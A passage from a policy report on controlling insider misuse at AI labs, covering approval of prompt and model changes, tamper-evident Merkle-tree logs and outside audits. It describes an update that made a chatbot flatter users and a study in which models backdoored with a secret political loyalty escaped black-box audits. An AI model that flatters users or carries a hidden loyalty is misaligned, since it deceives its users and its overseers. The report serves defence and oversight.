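The signers must also be willing to act on evidence that is hard to measure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. The company later acknowledged that it had released the update because other test results looked good, even though some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. Safety signers who can refuse only when a test score falls would have approved that update.

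After approval, the lab releases the change to a small share of users chosen at random. For a chatbot with a billion users, even 1 percent is 10 million people, so the lab should start much lower. The trial still has to include enough conversations to reveal rare failures. If the change causes one dangerous answer in every 100,000 conversations, the lab has to monitor about 300,000 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing one. An insider could also write an instruction that takes effect on a date after the trial ends, which is another reason for approvers to read the full text.

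### Checking that the served model is the approved one

Each server can hash the weights it has loaded and compare the result with the hash of the approved version. Banerjee and Aarne want labs to repeat this check periodically.

Labs often compress a model to make it cheaper to run and split it across many chips, so the files on the servers have different hashes from the checkpoint that the testers approved. The lab has to approve this conversion as well, test the converted model, and record the hashes of the new files. A signed record should link those hashes to the original checkpoint.

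A server that an insider controls could also report the right hash while running the wrong model. Banerjee and Aarne suggest running the check through a hardware-enforced channel, so that the server's software can't fake the result. The check should include the prompt and filter settings, since someone could change these without changing the weights.

Once a change is live, the lab publishes the new prompt with its date and the stated reason. xAI publishes prompts on GitHub for both the Grok chat assistant and the bot that replies on X, but a collection like this is useful only if the release system updates it. A lab may want to keep some lines private, such as those that would help people evade a filter. It can publish a hash of those lines instead, so that an auditor who later sees the text can confirm that the lab hasn't rewritten it. Public logs, which the next section covers, make such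 a record harder to alter.

Emergency access lets one person restore an earlier prompt if something goes wrong. It should allow a return only to the last approved version, because otherwise someone could bring back a prompt that the lab had withdrawn as harmful. The July failure at xAI came from old instructions that were still in the system, so a lab should also delete retired prompts from its servers and keep copies only in the archive.

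### Publishing the rules for model behaviour

A prompt gives instructions for one product, and a reader may struggle to tell which lines matter. Forethought wants labs to share their model specifications as well, and to have models refuse to help anyone stage a coup. A published specification lets outsiders compare the model's answers with the lab's stated rules.

A published specification restrains leaders more than a second signature does. A chief executive who wants the model to favour a political party would have to announce this in the specification or break a published rule, and employees could point to the breach. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* similarly argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with loyalties that a lab documents openly, but that secret loyalties need technical detection.

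This only works if the rules are specific. xAI said it was committed to political neutrality while it made the edits that the Times studied, and its defenders could argue that the edits corrected an existing bias. Banerjee and Aarne concede that any judgement of neutrality is partly subjective. A rule that the model must not consult its owner's opinions before answering political questions is much easier to test.

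A lab could also rewrite its rules to fit what it had already done. Changes to the rules should therefore have the slowest approval process, requiring a signer appointed by the board, a week's delay, and publication of the old and new wording before they take effect. Each prompt edit should cite the rule it serves. An approver who finds that an edit conflicts with the rules must refuse it or send the conflict to the people who can change the rules.

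### Versions with the safeguards removed

Labs need versions of their models that don't refuse dangerous requests, often called helpful-only models. Testers use them to find out what a model could do for someone who had defeated its safeguards. Employees may also use models with fewer restrictions than the public version. Stix and colleagues propose that labs grant internal access in tiers, based on what each person needs and possibly on a security clearance.

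In the sample table, one of the two signers for access to such a model comes from the safety staff. Safety researchers are among its main users, so that signer should come from a different team than the requester. Otherwise two colleagues who work together on dangerous tests could approve each other's access indefinitely.

Most testers don't need to chat freely with the model. The lab can let a team measuring whether the model can help with cyberattacks submit a reviewed set of test questions and receive the results. Anyone planning a real attack would have to get the reviewer to approve their questions. Researchers who do need free conversation can use accounts whose transcripts go to a reviewer outside their team.

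A lab can reduce the risk further by making the unrestricted version only when a test requires it and deleting it afterwards. This takes some computing power each time, but no copy is kept that an executive could demand to use. Executives rarely run capability tests themselves, so they have little reason to have an account on such a model. Any request from an executive for access should go to the oversight board that Stix and colleagues propose.

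An administrator may be able to remove safeguards without using a separate model, by exempting one account from the filters or giving it a different system prompt. These exemptions are easy to forget, so the lab needs a list of every account that has one, with each exemption's owner and expiry date. Creating an exemption should require the same approval as access to a helpful-only model.

### Change control in finance and aviation

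Financial firms have long separated the people who write software from those who release it, and a 2012 failure at the US brokerage Knight Capital shows why. On 1 August, the firm installed new trading code, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. An order type used by the new code triggered an abandoned function on that server, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that no second technician had reviewed the installation.

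As at xAI, the damage came from old material that the people making the update did not know was still active. Comparing hashes across all eight servers would have revealed Knight's mistake before trading opened. A lab can copy this part of change control almost unchanged by requiring a written request, a separate tester, a check of every server and a tested way to undo the change.

Aircraft software developers can trace instructions to their effects in a way that AI labs can't. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, so an engineer can work out which functions a change might affect. For the most critical software, someone other than the author has to do much of the checking.

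Nobody can trace the effects of a sentence in a system prompt this way. The line about matching the tone of a post concerned style, yet xAI found that it led Grok to reinforce hate speech. The company learned this after the public had seen the hate speech, by deleting lines and watching the results. Labs have to rely on broad testing instead, which can reveal problems only on subjects the testers thought to include.

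No outside regulator has to approve these changes either. An aircraft manufacturer needs an aviation authority's approval for a major change to flight software, and airlines then install it aircraft by aircraft. A lab needs only its own staff's approval, and within minutes it can change the answers that a billion people receive. It can reverse the change just as quickly, but people will already have received answers from the changed model.

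A lab could impose a delay of several days on itself, but it sometimes needs to act at once, for example when users discover how to get weapon instructions out of the model. An emergency route for such cases should allow only a return to the last approved version or a block on categories of request that the approvers agreed on in advance. It should not let one person add any restriction immediately, even if loosening one requires a quorum, because the February 2025 change at xAI was a restriction and it hid criticism of the owner.

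## Keeping a log that insiders cannot quietly alter

Some improper actions will go ahead even in a lab with good approval rules. An engineer may misuse emergency access, an approver may sign without reading, or someone may find a bypass. The lab then depends on its log, the record its systems keep of who did what. A log can't block an action, but investigators can use it to find out what happened. It can also deter people, so RAND wants employees to know that the lab monitors what they do with the model weights.

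A log does not deter insiders who can edit it. In August 2013, US officials told the Associated Press that Edward Snowden had deleted or bypassed logs, making it hard for them to establish what he had taken. Snowden later said he had left traces on purpose. Either way, he was a system administrator, and on most computers an administrator can change any file, including the log of their own actions.

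### What each entry should hold

At its lowest security level, RAND asks only for a record of which account opened the weights and when. Someone investigating a suspicious copy a year later would need more, at minimum the details in this invented entry.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Engineer 417, logged in with a physical key | Question the right person, or find out who had the key |
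| What | Copied the full weights to the Ohio site | Check that the copy is still there and is the only one |
| When | 3 March, 14:02 | Compare the time with door and network records |
| Which checkpoint | The file's hash | Tell a public model from an unreleased one |
| Who approved | Custodian 12 and security officer 5, with the time each signed | See whether they had time to read the request |
| Stated reason | New servers, purchase order 8812 | Check whether the servers exist |

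An AI agent's entry also needs the name of the person who started it. Refused and cancelled requests belong in the log too.

The log should include the records of dataset changes and training checkpoints that Banerjee and Aarne propose, along with each checkpoint's test results, so that staff who later find poisoned data can work out which step let it in.

### From an ordinary log to a hash chain

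An ordinary log is a text file that programs add lines to, so an administrator can delete a line without leaving a gap that a later reader would see.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an administrator changes entry 501 from a record of an engineer copying a checkpoint to a record of a routine test, the entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 502. The administrator can update the hash stored in entry 502, but that changes entry 502's own hash, so entry 503 no longer matches, and so on up to the newest entry.

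An administrator who alters an entry can have a computer recompute all the later hashes automatically. A billion entries of one kilobyte each come to a terabyte, which a server can hash in roughly an hour. The rewritten chain would be consistent, but it would end in a different hash, so anyone who had kept a copy of the original final hash where the administrator couldn't reach it would see the change.

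Checking a hash chain also takes a lot of data. To prove that one early entry belongs to a chain of a billion entries, the lab would have to supply at least a 32-byte hash for every later entry, or about 32 gigabytes.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes that proof much smaller. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single top hash remains. Here is a tree for four entries about one request: an engineer asks to copy a checkpoint (A), a custodian approves (B), a security officer approves (C), and the system makes the copy (D).

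```
                  Top hash
                /          \
          Hash AB            Hash CD
          /     \            /     \
     Hash A   Hash B    Hash C   Hash D
        |        |         |        |
        A        B         C        D
```

If someone later changes entry C to name a different officer, Hash C changes, and so do Hash CD and the top hash.

To prove that entry C is in the log, the lab gives an auditor entry C, Hash D and Hash AB. The auditor hashes C, combines the result with Hash D to get Hash CD, and combines that with Hash AB to get the top hash. If this matches the top hash the auditor already holds, entry C is in the log. The auditor does not need to see the other three entries.

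The proof for a log of four entries takes two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of about a billion entries (2^30) therefore needs a proof of 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A lab's log could reach that size in a year if 10,000 AI agents each took 300 logged actions a day.

*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) specifies a widely used form of the tree. The software adds one marker byte before hashing an entry and a different one before hashing a pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair as an entry.

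A consistency proof shows that a longer log still contains the earlier one unchanged. If the log above grew from four entries to eight, the auditor would need only one more hash, covering the four new entries. Combining it with the old top hash should give the new top hash. For a billion entries, a consistency proof takes at most 31 hashes.

### Giving the top hash to people outside the lab

An insider who can also replace the top hash can defeat these proofs, so the lab should send each new top hash to several parties that do not answer to it, such as an outside auditor, a university and the signer appointed by the board. A year of hourly top hashes takes up about 280 kilobytes and reveals nothing about the entries. Surety, a US company that certifies the dates of documents, began printing a weekly hash in The New York Times in 1995, so rewriting its earlier records undetected would also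 have required replacing the printed copies.

The lab could still keep two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the board. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it to the log's users to compare the top hashes they receive. They describe methods for doing so as an active area of research.

A lab with a few known outside parties can use a quorum to keep insiders from showing conflicting logs to different auditors. Each party signs a new top hash only after checking a consistency proof against the last one it signed. If there are three parties, auditors accept only top hashes signed by at least two of them. Two conflicting logs would then need four signatures from three parties, so at least one party would have to sign both.

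An insider could also remove an entry before the next top hash goes out. In Certificate Transparency, the log returns a signed receipt as soon as it accepts an entry, and must add the entry to the tree within a fixed time. A lab can have its key system release the weights only after it gets this receipt, and send copies of the receipt to the requester and the approvers. If the entry is still missing after the fixed time, the receipt is evidence of tampering.

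A chief executive could order staff to switch off the log, but the outside parties would notice within the hour that no top hash had arrived. Their contracts should specify whom they must tell.

### The public precedent

Certificate Transparency has used Merkle trees in public for more than a decade. Browsers check a website's identity using a certificate, a small signed file issued by a company called a certificate authority. Any authority can issue a certificate for any site. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, issued a false certificate for Google's sites, which let them impersonate Google. Authorities now enter certificates in public logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject certificates that lack signed receipts from those logs.

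Website owners, or monitors working for them, have to look for certificates the owners did not order, because the logs do not detect false certificates. Laurie and colleagues require a monitor to inspect every new entry in each log it watches. The monitor should also check the log's signature and confirm that the entries produce the published top hash.

Misuse recorded in a log can go unnoticed if the owner doesn't check it, as happened to Cloudflare, a US internet company that runs such logs itself. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates without permission for the address of the company's public DNS service. The first dated from February 2024, and Cloudflare learned of the problem from outsiders about a year and a half later. It had no evidence that anyone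 had exploited the certificates.

"We failed three times," Cloudflare said, as quoted in iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS*. Its alert system ignored certificates for numeric addresses, it did not filter alerts well enough, and it had not switched alerts on for all its domains because there were so many alerts. According to Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available*, the alert system had been separate from the one that recorded the certificates Cloudflare issued itself. The company now filters out its own certificates, so customers are alerted only to unexpected ones.

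A lab can match each log entry to an approved request and send people only the entries that don't match. With a billion entries a year, or 2.7 million a day, even one unmatched entry in 100,000 would produce 27 alerts a day. For the systems that hold the weights, RAND's SL4 goes further and requires every communication to fit a short list of understood behaviours. Anything else raises an alert until staff add it to the list or treat it as a breach. Adding a behaviour to the list should require a quorum.

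Website owners also have a strong reason to watch the logs, since a false certificate could harm their customers. Few people in a lab have as much reason to check an entry about someone else's checkpoint. To make up for this, a lab could send each employee a weekly list of the actions and approvals recorded under their name, much as banks send statements. If a custodian sees an approval they never gave, either their key was stolen or the entry was forged.

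### Storage that nobody can rewrite

A Merkle tree reveals that someone has destroyed an entry but can't restore it, so the lab also needs storage that protects the entries themselves. US securities rules have long required brokers to keep many records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase. In 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission relaxed this to also allow systems that keep a complete, time-stamped trail of every change. An AI lab could choose either option, but with the second, a failure in the trail could lose the original entry.

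Banerjee and Aarne suggest storing logs on write-once drives, which become read-only once data is recorded, or on a blockchain, where many computers hold copies of the same chain of entries. At SL2, RAND asks for a system that lets staff add entries but not edit them.

Write-once rules enforced by software don't protect a log from insiders who have permission to override them. Amazon's cloud storage, for example, has a "governance" mode, in which users with a special permission can delete a file before its retention period ends, and a "compliance" mode, in which even the account's owner can do so only by closing the account. Someone judging a lab should ask which mode it uses and who can close the account.

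At SL4, RAND wants hardware to protect the logs. It suggests sending them through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, to a separate network with no other connections. An insider on the lab's main network could send false or useless entries to the log but couldn't change or delete old ones.

The diode stops the protected log from sending anything back, including receipts or an alert that an entry failed to arrive. The sender should therefore number the entries to make gaps visible. To provide receipts, a lab could keep one log on the main network to sign them and a second copy behind the diode. Someone who can read both should compare their top hashes every day.

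People still have to enter the protected room that holds the logs to repair the machines, and they could damage the drives. At SL4, RAND requires the lab to record everyone who enters the area around the weights, on paper and electronically. The log room needs the same rule, and the people who administer the logs should not be the weight custodians.

### What a matching hash proves

A matching top hash proves that nobody has changed the entries since the log produced that hash. It doesn't prove that the systems logged everything that happened, or that any entry was true when written.

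An engineer can type a false reason in the log. A thief with a custodian's key will create an entry that names the custodian, and someone who has altered the logging software can make it record the wrong checkpoint. The lab can prevent some false entries by having each approver's physical key sign the exact text of the request, so that an administrator can't invent an approval. Software outside the engineer's control should compute the checkpoint's hash.

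The outside copies prove that an entry existed by the time the lab sent out a certain top hash, but not when the action took place, because someone may have entered it days late.

| What an insider does | What can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Changes or deletes an old entry | The outside copies of the top hash |
| Removes an entry before the next top hash goes out | The receipt held by the approvers |
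| Shows different logs to different people | A comparison of their top hashes |
| Enters a false reason | Documents or colleagues that contradict it |
| Never makes an entry | Records kept by someone else |

### Finding the missing entries

The last row of the table is the hardest case, because hashing can't protect an entry that was never written. To find the omission, the lab has to compare the log with records the insider doesn't control.

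Computing bills can help reveal jobs missing from a lab's log. If a lab rents 10,000 chips for a 30-day month, it pays for 7.2 million chip-hours. If the jobs in its log add up to 6.9 million, staff have to explain the other 300,000. Idle and broken machines may account for most of them. The comparison works only if the cloud company also reports how busy the chips were, since a lab that reserves chips pays the same whether it uses them or not. A lab with its own data centre can use electricity readings, because busy chips draw much more power than idle ones.

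Monthly totals won't reveal small jobs. Fine-tuning a model on 64 chips for ten hours uses 640 chip-hours, less than 0.01 percent of the example bill. To catch it, the lab has to compare the records for each machine hour by hour and investigate any chip that was busy without a job in the log.

Network records can reveal copying of the model weights. Each approved copy has a known size, so approved transfers should account for nearly all the data that leaves the training network, and even the 200 gigabytes a thief might need would stand out. The comparison is harder on the servers that answer the public. The lab could use the number of tokens it billed to customers to estimate how much text those servers should have sent, but the technical data sent with each answer makes the estimate rough.

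Comparing the log with door records can reveal missing entries for physical access. Comparing it with a list of the files in storage can do the same for checkpoints, since every checkpoint should have an entry recording its creation. The security team can also test the log by copying a dummy file without warning the people who run it, then checking that an entry appears.

Different people have to control the two records being compared. An administrator who runs both the log and the traffic counters could alter them to agree. Records held by the cloud company, the internet carrier and the electricity supplier are the most useful check on executives, because the lab's staff don't control them.

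*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes equipment that would help outsiders check a facility's computing themselves. In principle, the facility could add it to existing AI hardware using off-the-shelf parts. The design depends on guards and inspections to ensure that devices are wired correctly, and it has not yet been tested in a laboratory.

### Who may read the log

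A complete log would be valuable to a competitor because dataset names and the sequence of experiments could reveal what the lab plans to build next. The log would also show when each employee worked and which files they opened. An executive could search it to find out who had read a document before it reached a regulator or a journalist.

The lab can limit this by giving each group only the entries it needs.

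| Reader | What they see |
|---|---|
| Each employee | Entries under their own name |
| Security staff | Unmatched entries, and others when a recorded investigation requires them |
| Auditor who reports to the board | Every entry |
| Outside parties who hold the top hash | Hashes only |

The log should record each time someone reads it. A search for everything one named employee has done should need two signatures, one from outside that employee's management chain. Executives should have no direct access to the log.

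Hashes let the lab disclose a single entry without revealing the other billion. If a court asks who approved a particular release, the lab can hand over that entry and its 30 hashes. The court can then confirm that the entry comes from the log whose top hash outsiders hold.

A bare hash can still leak information, because outsiders can guess an entry's contents and check the guess. Someone who suspects that a certain employee approved a certain file on 3 March can write out that entry, hash it and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and reveal the number only when the lab discloses the entry. The size of the tree also shows how many entries there are, so a sudden rise might alert an outsider to a new training run. Certificate Transparency has a related problem because its logs are fully public. Laurie and colleagues warn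 that attackers can search them for the names of sites that would otherwise be hard to find.

Privacy law may require a lab to delete old records about its staff. The lab can erase an entry's text and random number but keep its hash, and every other proof will still work. An insider could use this rule to destroy evidence, so each deletion should require a quorum's approval and its own log entry.

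With hashes alone, an outsider can confirm that the lab hasn't rewritten its records, but can't tell whether those records describe good conduct.

### What labs have promised

The most relevant public commitment is in Anthropic's (2026) Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of security and safety goals. One goal, called "eyes on everything", is to keep complete, central records of all the company's critical AI development activities. Anthropic plans to have AI search these records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff and AI agents. Its stated reasons include preventing theft and sabotage, and ensuring that neither insiders nor AI models have manipulated its training.

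The target date is 1 January 2027, and the goal was still open in the 19 October 2026 version. The May version (Anthropic, 2026) had the same wording and date. Anthropic thinks its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and expects to have achieved most of its goals by then. If AI progresses that fast, there is little room for delay.

The goal does not mention hash chains, write-once storage or copies held by outsiders, so Anthropic could meet it with a central database that its own administrators can edit. It also does not define "critical". The public roadmap omits some details to protect trade secrets and avoid helping attackers. The full version goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

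Anthropic can change its goals at any time, although it says it will try not to weaken one merely because it has failed to meet it. It has already moved the deadline for another security project from May to September. In October it disclosed that it had stopped routinely reviewing a sample of its post-training data against its published principles for the model's behaviour, because the review found nothing that existing checks had missed. Malicious insiders are rare, so analysing the records will also find nothing in most months, and Anthropic might drop that analysis too if it applied the same standard.

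Anthropic now signs all internal token traffic, the text that passes to and from its models, to detect alterations. It says this has caught one fault, which was harmless and extremely rare. It has also built a prototype that checks whether answers come from a specific set of weights. In *Previous goals* (2026), Anthropic explained that it feared sophisticated attackers might modify a model after training. Signatures can show that nobody altered a message, but the company would still need a log to show that nobody had deleted one.

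OpenAI's nearest equivalent is the write-once storage that its September guidelines recommend for agents' transcripts. No frontier lab appears to have publicly promised to give outsiders the top hashes of its logs, although doing so would take almost no money or effort and reveal almost nothing about its research.

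## Having outsiders audit the approvals, the logs and the model

Someone still has to read the log and judge whether the approvals it records were sound. Lab staff can't do this convincingly when they are reviewing their own executives' actions. An outside auditor can check whether a control exists on paper, whether it worked over a period, and whether anyone has tampered with the model itself. These checks need different evidence, and a lab can pass one and fail another.

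| What the auditor examines | Main evidence | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The control on paper | Written rules, software settings, the list of approvers | Whether staff follow the rules or use a bypass |
| The control in operation | A year of log entries, records from other systems, staged violations | Actions that left no trace, and tampering before the year began |
| The model | Training data, hashes, tests of the model's behaviour | Hidden behaviour that the tests never set off |

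### The precedent in company accounts

After accounting frauds at the US companies Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. The managers of a listed company must assess its internal controls, the procedures that keep its financial records accurate. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. Auditors typically follow a payment from the order to the ledger, note who approved it, and test whether staff took the same steps for other payments.

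Technology suppliers often commission a similar report on their security, called SOC 2. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year. If a lab advertises a SOC 2 report without naming the type, customers can't tell whether anyone tested the controls in use.

Suppose an auditor is checking the rule that two people must approve every full copy of a model's weights. The auditor first checks the storage software for accounts that can skip approval, then gets a list of the year's large transfers from the storage and network systems, not from the team that runs the approvals. For each transfer, the auditor looks for two signatures, checks whether either signer reported to the requester, and confirms that the copy is where the request said it would be.

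Another well-known weakness of company audits is that the company under audit pays the auditor. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Refusing to approve Enron's accounts would have put both payments at risk. Companies still pay their auditors, but the 2002 law barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit and made the board's audit committee responsible for hiring them. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms.

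An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more accurately when they are independent of the companies they audit. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and other economists randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

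### How many log entries to read

Auditors of company accounts read a sample of transactions, and an auditor of a lab's log could do the same. If 0.1 percent of entries are improper, a random sample of 3,000 entries has about a 95 percent chance of containing at least one improper entry (1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95). At five minutes an entry, one person could read the sample in about six weeks.

An insider who steals a model may need only one improper approval. If a log of 100,000 entries contains a single improper one, a random sample of 3,000 has a 3 percent chance of including it. An auditor would have to read 95,000 entries to have a 95 percent chance of reading the improper one, which would take one person about four years.

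Random sampling suits company accounts because a few wrong invoices barely change the total. At a lab, one wrongful copy of the weights could cause the entire loss. If an auditor checks 3,000 random entries and finds no problem, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.1 percent of all entries are improper. A log of a million entries could still contain almost 1,000 improper ones.

The auditor can do much better with the same effort by reading every entry that could involve serious harm and sampling the rest. The figures in this table are invented.

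| Type of entry | Entries in the year | Entries the auditor reads |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies of weights | 40 | 40 |
| Changes to approval rules, approvers or logging | 160 | 160 |
| Uses of emergency access | 300 | 300 |
| Access to models without safeguards | 500 | 500 |
| Everything else | 99,000 | 2,000, chosen at random |

Suppose the auditor believes there is a 90 percent chance that the one improper entry is in the top four groups. The chance of reading it is then just over 90 percent, instead of 3 percent. If a careful reader would recognize the entry as improper half the time, the overall chance of catching it is about 45 percent.

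An insider who knows which groups of log entries the auditor reads in full will try to get their own entry into another group, for example by describing a full copy as a routine backup. The auditor should therefore sort entries by the transfer's size, destination and file hash rather than by the description that staff typed. The auditor should also look closely at approvals signed within seconds of the request and at copies made shortly before someone resigned.

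An AI model could read every entry, but recent results are mixed. Three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). An auditor can still use AI to choose which entries people should read, but the AI shouldn't come from the lab under audit, because an insider could have tampered with it.

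### Testing with staged violations

Auditors who only sample the log will miss actions that were never logged, so they should also stage violations with dummy files, as a lab's own security team might. For example, an administrator might try to delete a log entry, or an engineer might request a copy of the weights with a false purchase order. The auditors record whether the control blocked the attempt and whether anyone reported it.

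If a control fails one time in ten, 29 staged violations have a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 299 if the control fails one time in a hundred. Most labs could stage 29 violations a year for each important control, but catching all of them would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the control fails less than about one time in ten.

The auditor should give the board a sealed list of planned tests beforehand, because a real thief who gets caught could claim to be working for the auditor. The board should also authorize the tests in writing, because an unauthorized attempt might break computer-crime law. Neither the chief executive nor anyone who runs the controls should know the dates.

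A useful test is to send signers an improper request in the chief executive's name. A refusal from a signer who doesn't suspect a test shows that the approval rule can constrain the chief executive. If most signers approve the request, the rule does little to stop the senior insiders Forethought is worried about, even if the records are complete.

### Looking for a secret loyalty in the model

A lab's approvals and logs may be in order all year while its model carries a secret loyalty that someone planted earlier. An auditor could try to find the loyalty by questioning the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) measures how well this works.

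Researchers tested small open models with up to 32 billion weights, each with a hidden loyalty to one politician that showed only in narrow circumstances. They questioned the models with five manual techniques and an automated auditing program, and varied how much the auditor knew in advance.

The manual techniques found nothing when the auditor didn't know who benefited, even if the auditor knew what triggered the behaviour. The automated program couldn't reliably tell the altered models from the originals. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the most successful technique exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of answers from one model. Most other combinations of technique and model did much worse.

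False alarms were also a problem. When the automated program had full information, the smallest altered model behaved loyally in 40 percent of its runs, while the unaltered version gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent. An auditor therefore needs a clean model for comparison, and a lab with a corrupted model may not have one.

A secret loyalty has to serve somebody, and *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that this helps defenders. An auditor could list 50 possible beneficiaries, such as the lab's executives, its main investors and several governments, and ask the model about each one. If asking about the right one exposed the loyalty in a tenth of answers, 30 answers per name would have a 96 percent chance of revealing it at least once. The whole list would need only 1,500 answers. In other versions of Lamerton and Roger's models, however, the best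 rate was about 3 percent, which would cut the chance to roughly 60 percent, and one version revealed nothing.

Checking the training data worked better. An AI model read samples of the data, rated how worrying each one was, and picked out planted examples even when they were a small part of the data, though its precision fell as they became rarer. The planted examples always made up at least about 3 percent of the data, so the result may not apply to a frontier lab's pre-training data, where a few hundred planted documents could be hidden among billions of others.

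The study covers only small models and one kind of loyalty, and larger models could be easier or harder to audit. Its results still favour letting auditors do more than chat with the model. Lamerton and Roger cite earlier work by Marks and colleagues in which auditors recovered some hidden objectives by examining a model's internal workings, while asking the model directly never succeeded under realistic conditions. Auditors should give more weight to a signed history of the model's training, backed by the training data, than to reassuring answers from the model.

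### How much access auditors need

Labs and regulators often promise outsiders "appropriate" access without saying what that includes. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with EU rules on general-purpose models, uses the word for the access given to outside evaluators. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) that they think match the Code's different standards.

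| Level | What evaluators can do and see | Matching phrase in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to the model, with minimal information about it | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | See some of the model's internal signals, with substantial information | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Examine and fine-tune the model fully, with comprehensive information | "More innovative" processes |

Lamerton and Roger's unsuccessful audits relied on questioning the models, so an auditor with AL1 access might well miss a secret loyalty. An auditor would need a higher access level to check the training data.

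Time limits matter too. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The access levels that Charnock and colleagues describe are for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping with weapons. An auditor of insider controls would need less access to the model and more to the approval software, the logs and the staff.

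An auditor with deeper access becomes another insider who could leak secrets or misuse an unrestricted model. Charnock and colleagues point to safeguards from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically, escorted visits, secure reading rooms and records of every file an evaluator opens. A lab should also apply its two-person rules to auditors, and let them see dataset records and approval histories without being able to copy the weights.

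### How much confidence an audit gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them at the lower levels, but could rule out significant company deception at the highest.

The paper recommends AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk as one of the first AAL-1 audits. The companies closest to the state of the art should aim for AAL-2, where auditors see more private information, depend less on company statements and assess the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible.

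Audits below AAL-4 may miss wrongdoing by the most senior insiders. An engineer who acts alone has to deceive the company, and an honest company will help the auditor catch that person. A chief executive can instruct staff to mislead the auditor, and only AAL-4 is meant to rule out that kind of deception.

Brundage and colleagues include theft by insiders, sabotage of AI systems and other failures of integrity in their category of information security. They also want auditors to examine how a company uses its computing hardware, since one that can't account for its chips may not know what its staff are doing or may be hiding something.

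They warn against judging a company by one well-run part of it. An auditor might find strict approvals around a lab's public model while staff freely copied an unreleased version. A careful test might also examine a trial system with a different prompt and filters from the public one. They therefore want audit findings to state their assumptions and lapse when those assumptions stop being true. On that principle, an audit of a two-person rule would lapse if the lab replaced the approval software or greatly enlarged the pool of approvers.

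To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends disclosing financial ties, using standard contracts so that labs can't shop for a lenient auditor, and imposing waiting periods before people move between labs and audit firms. It also calls for a body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors and for urgent work on other ways to pay them. Many of the paper's contributors work for organizations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could gain from wider auditing. The independence rules would also restrict auditors, so this interest doesn't undermine the case for the rules.

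### What legislators have proposed or required

Illinois has gone furthest towards making audits compulsory, with SB 315 providing for annual independent audits from 2028. An annual audit can test controls over a full year, but one that only compares a lab's policies with the law wouldn't detect that the lab doesn't use its approval system. A lab that expects its first audit in 2028 needs to start keeping reliable logs before the audited year begins, because an auditor can't recreate missing records.

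The 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would give labs a reason to invite auditors in, but it could encourage them to choose the most lenient certifier. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

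Another California bill, AB 1405, would create a state registry of AI auditors. In its 2025 form, it would also let people report an auditor's misconduct to the state. A registry makes it easier to find out who has audited a lab and whether anyone has complained about them. The registry wouldn't test whether an auditor can judge a quorum or check a Merkle tree, so a lab's board would still have to ask.

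### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Voluntary arrangements have moved faster than the law. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, and both companies signed the White House Accord, which calls for outside assessment.

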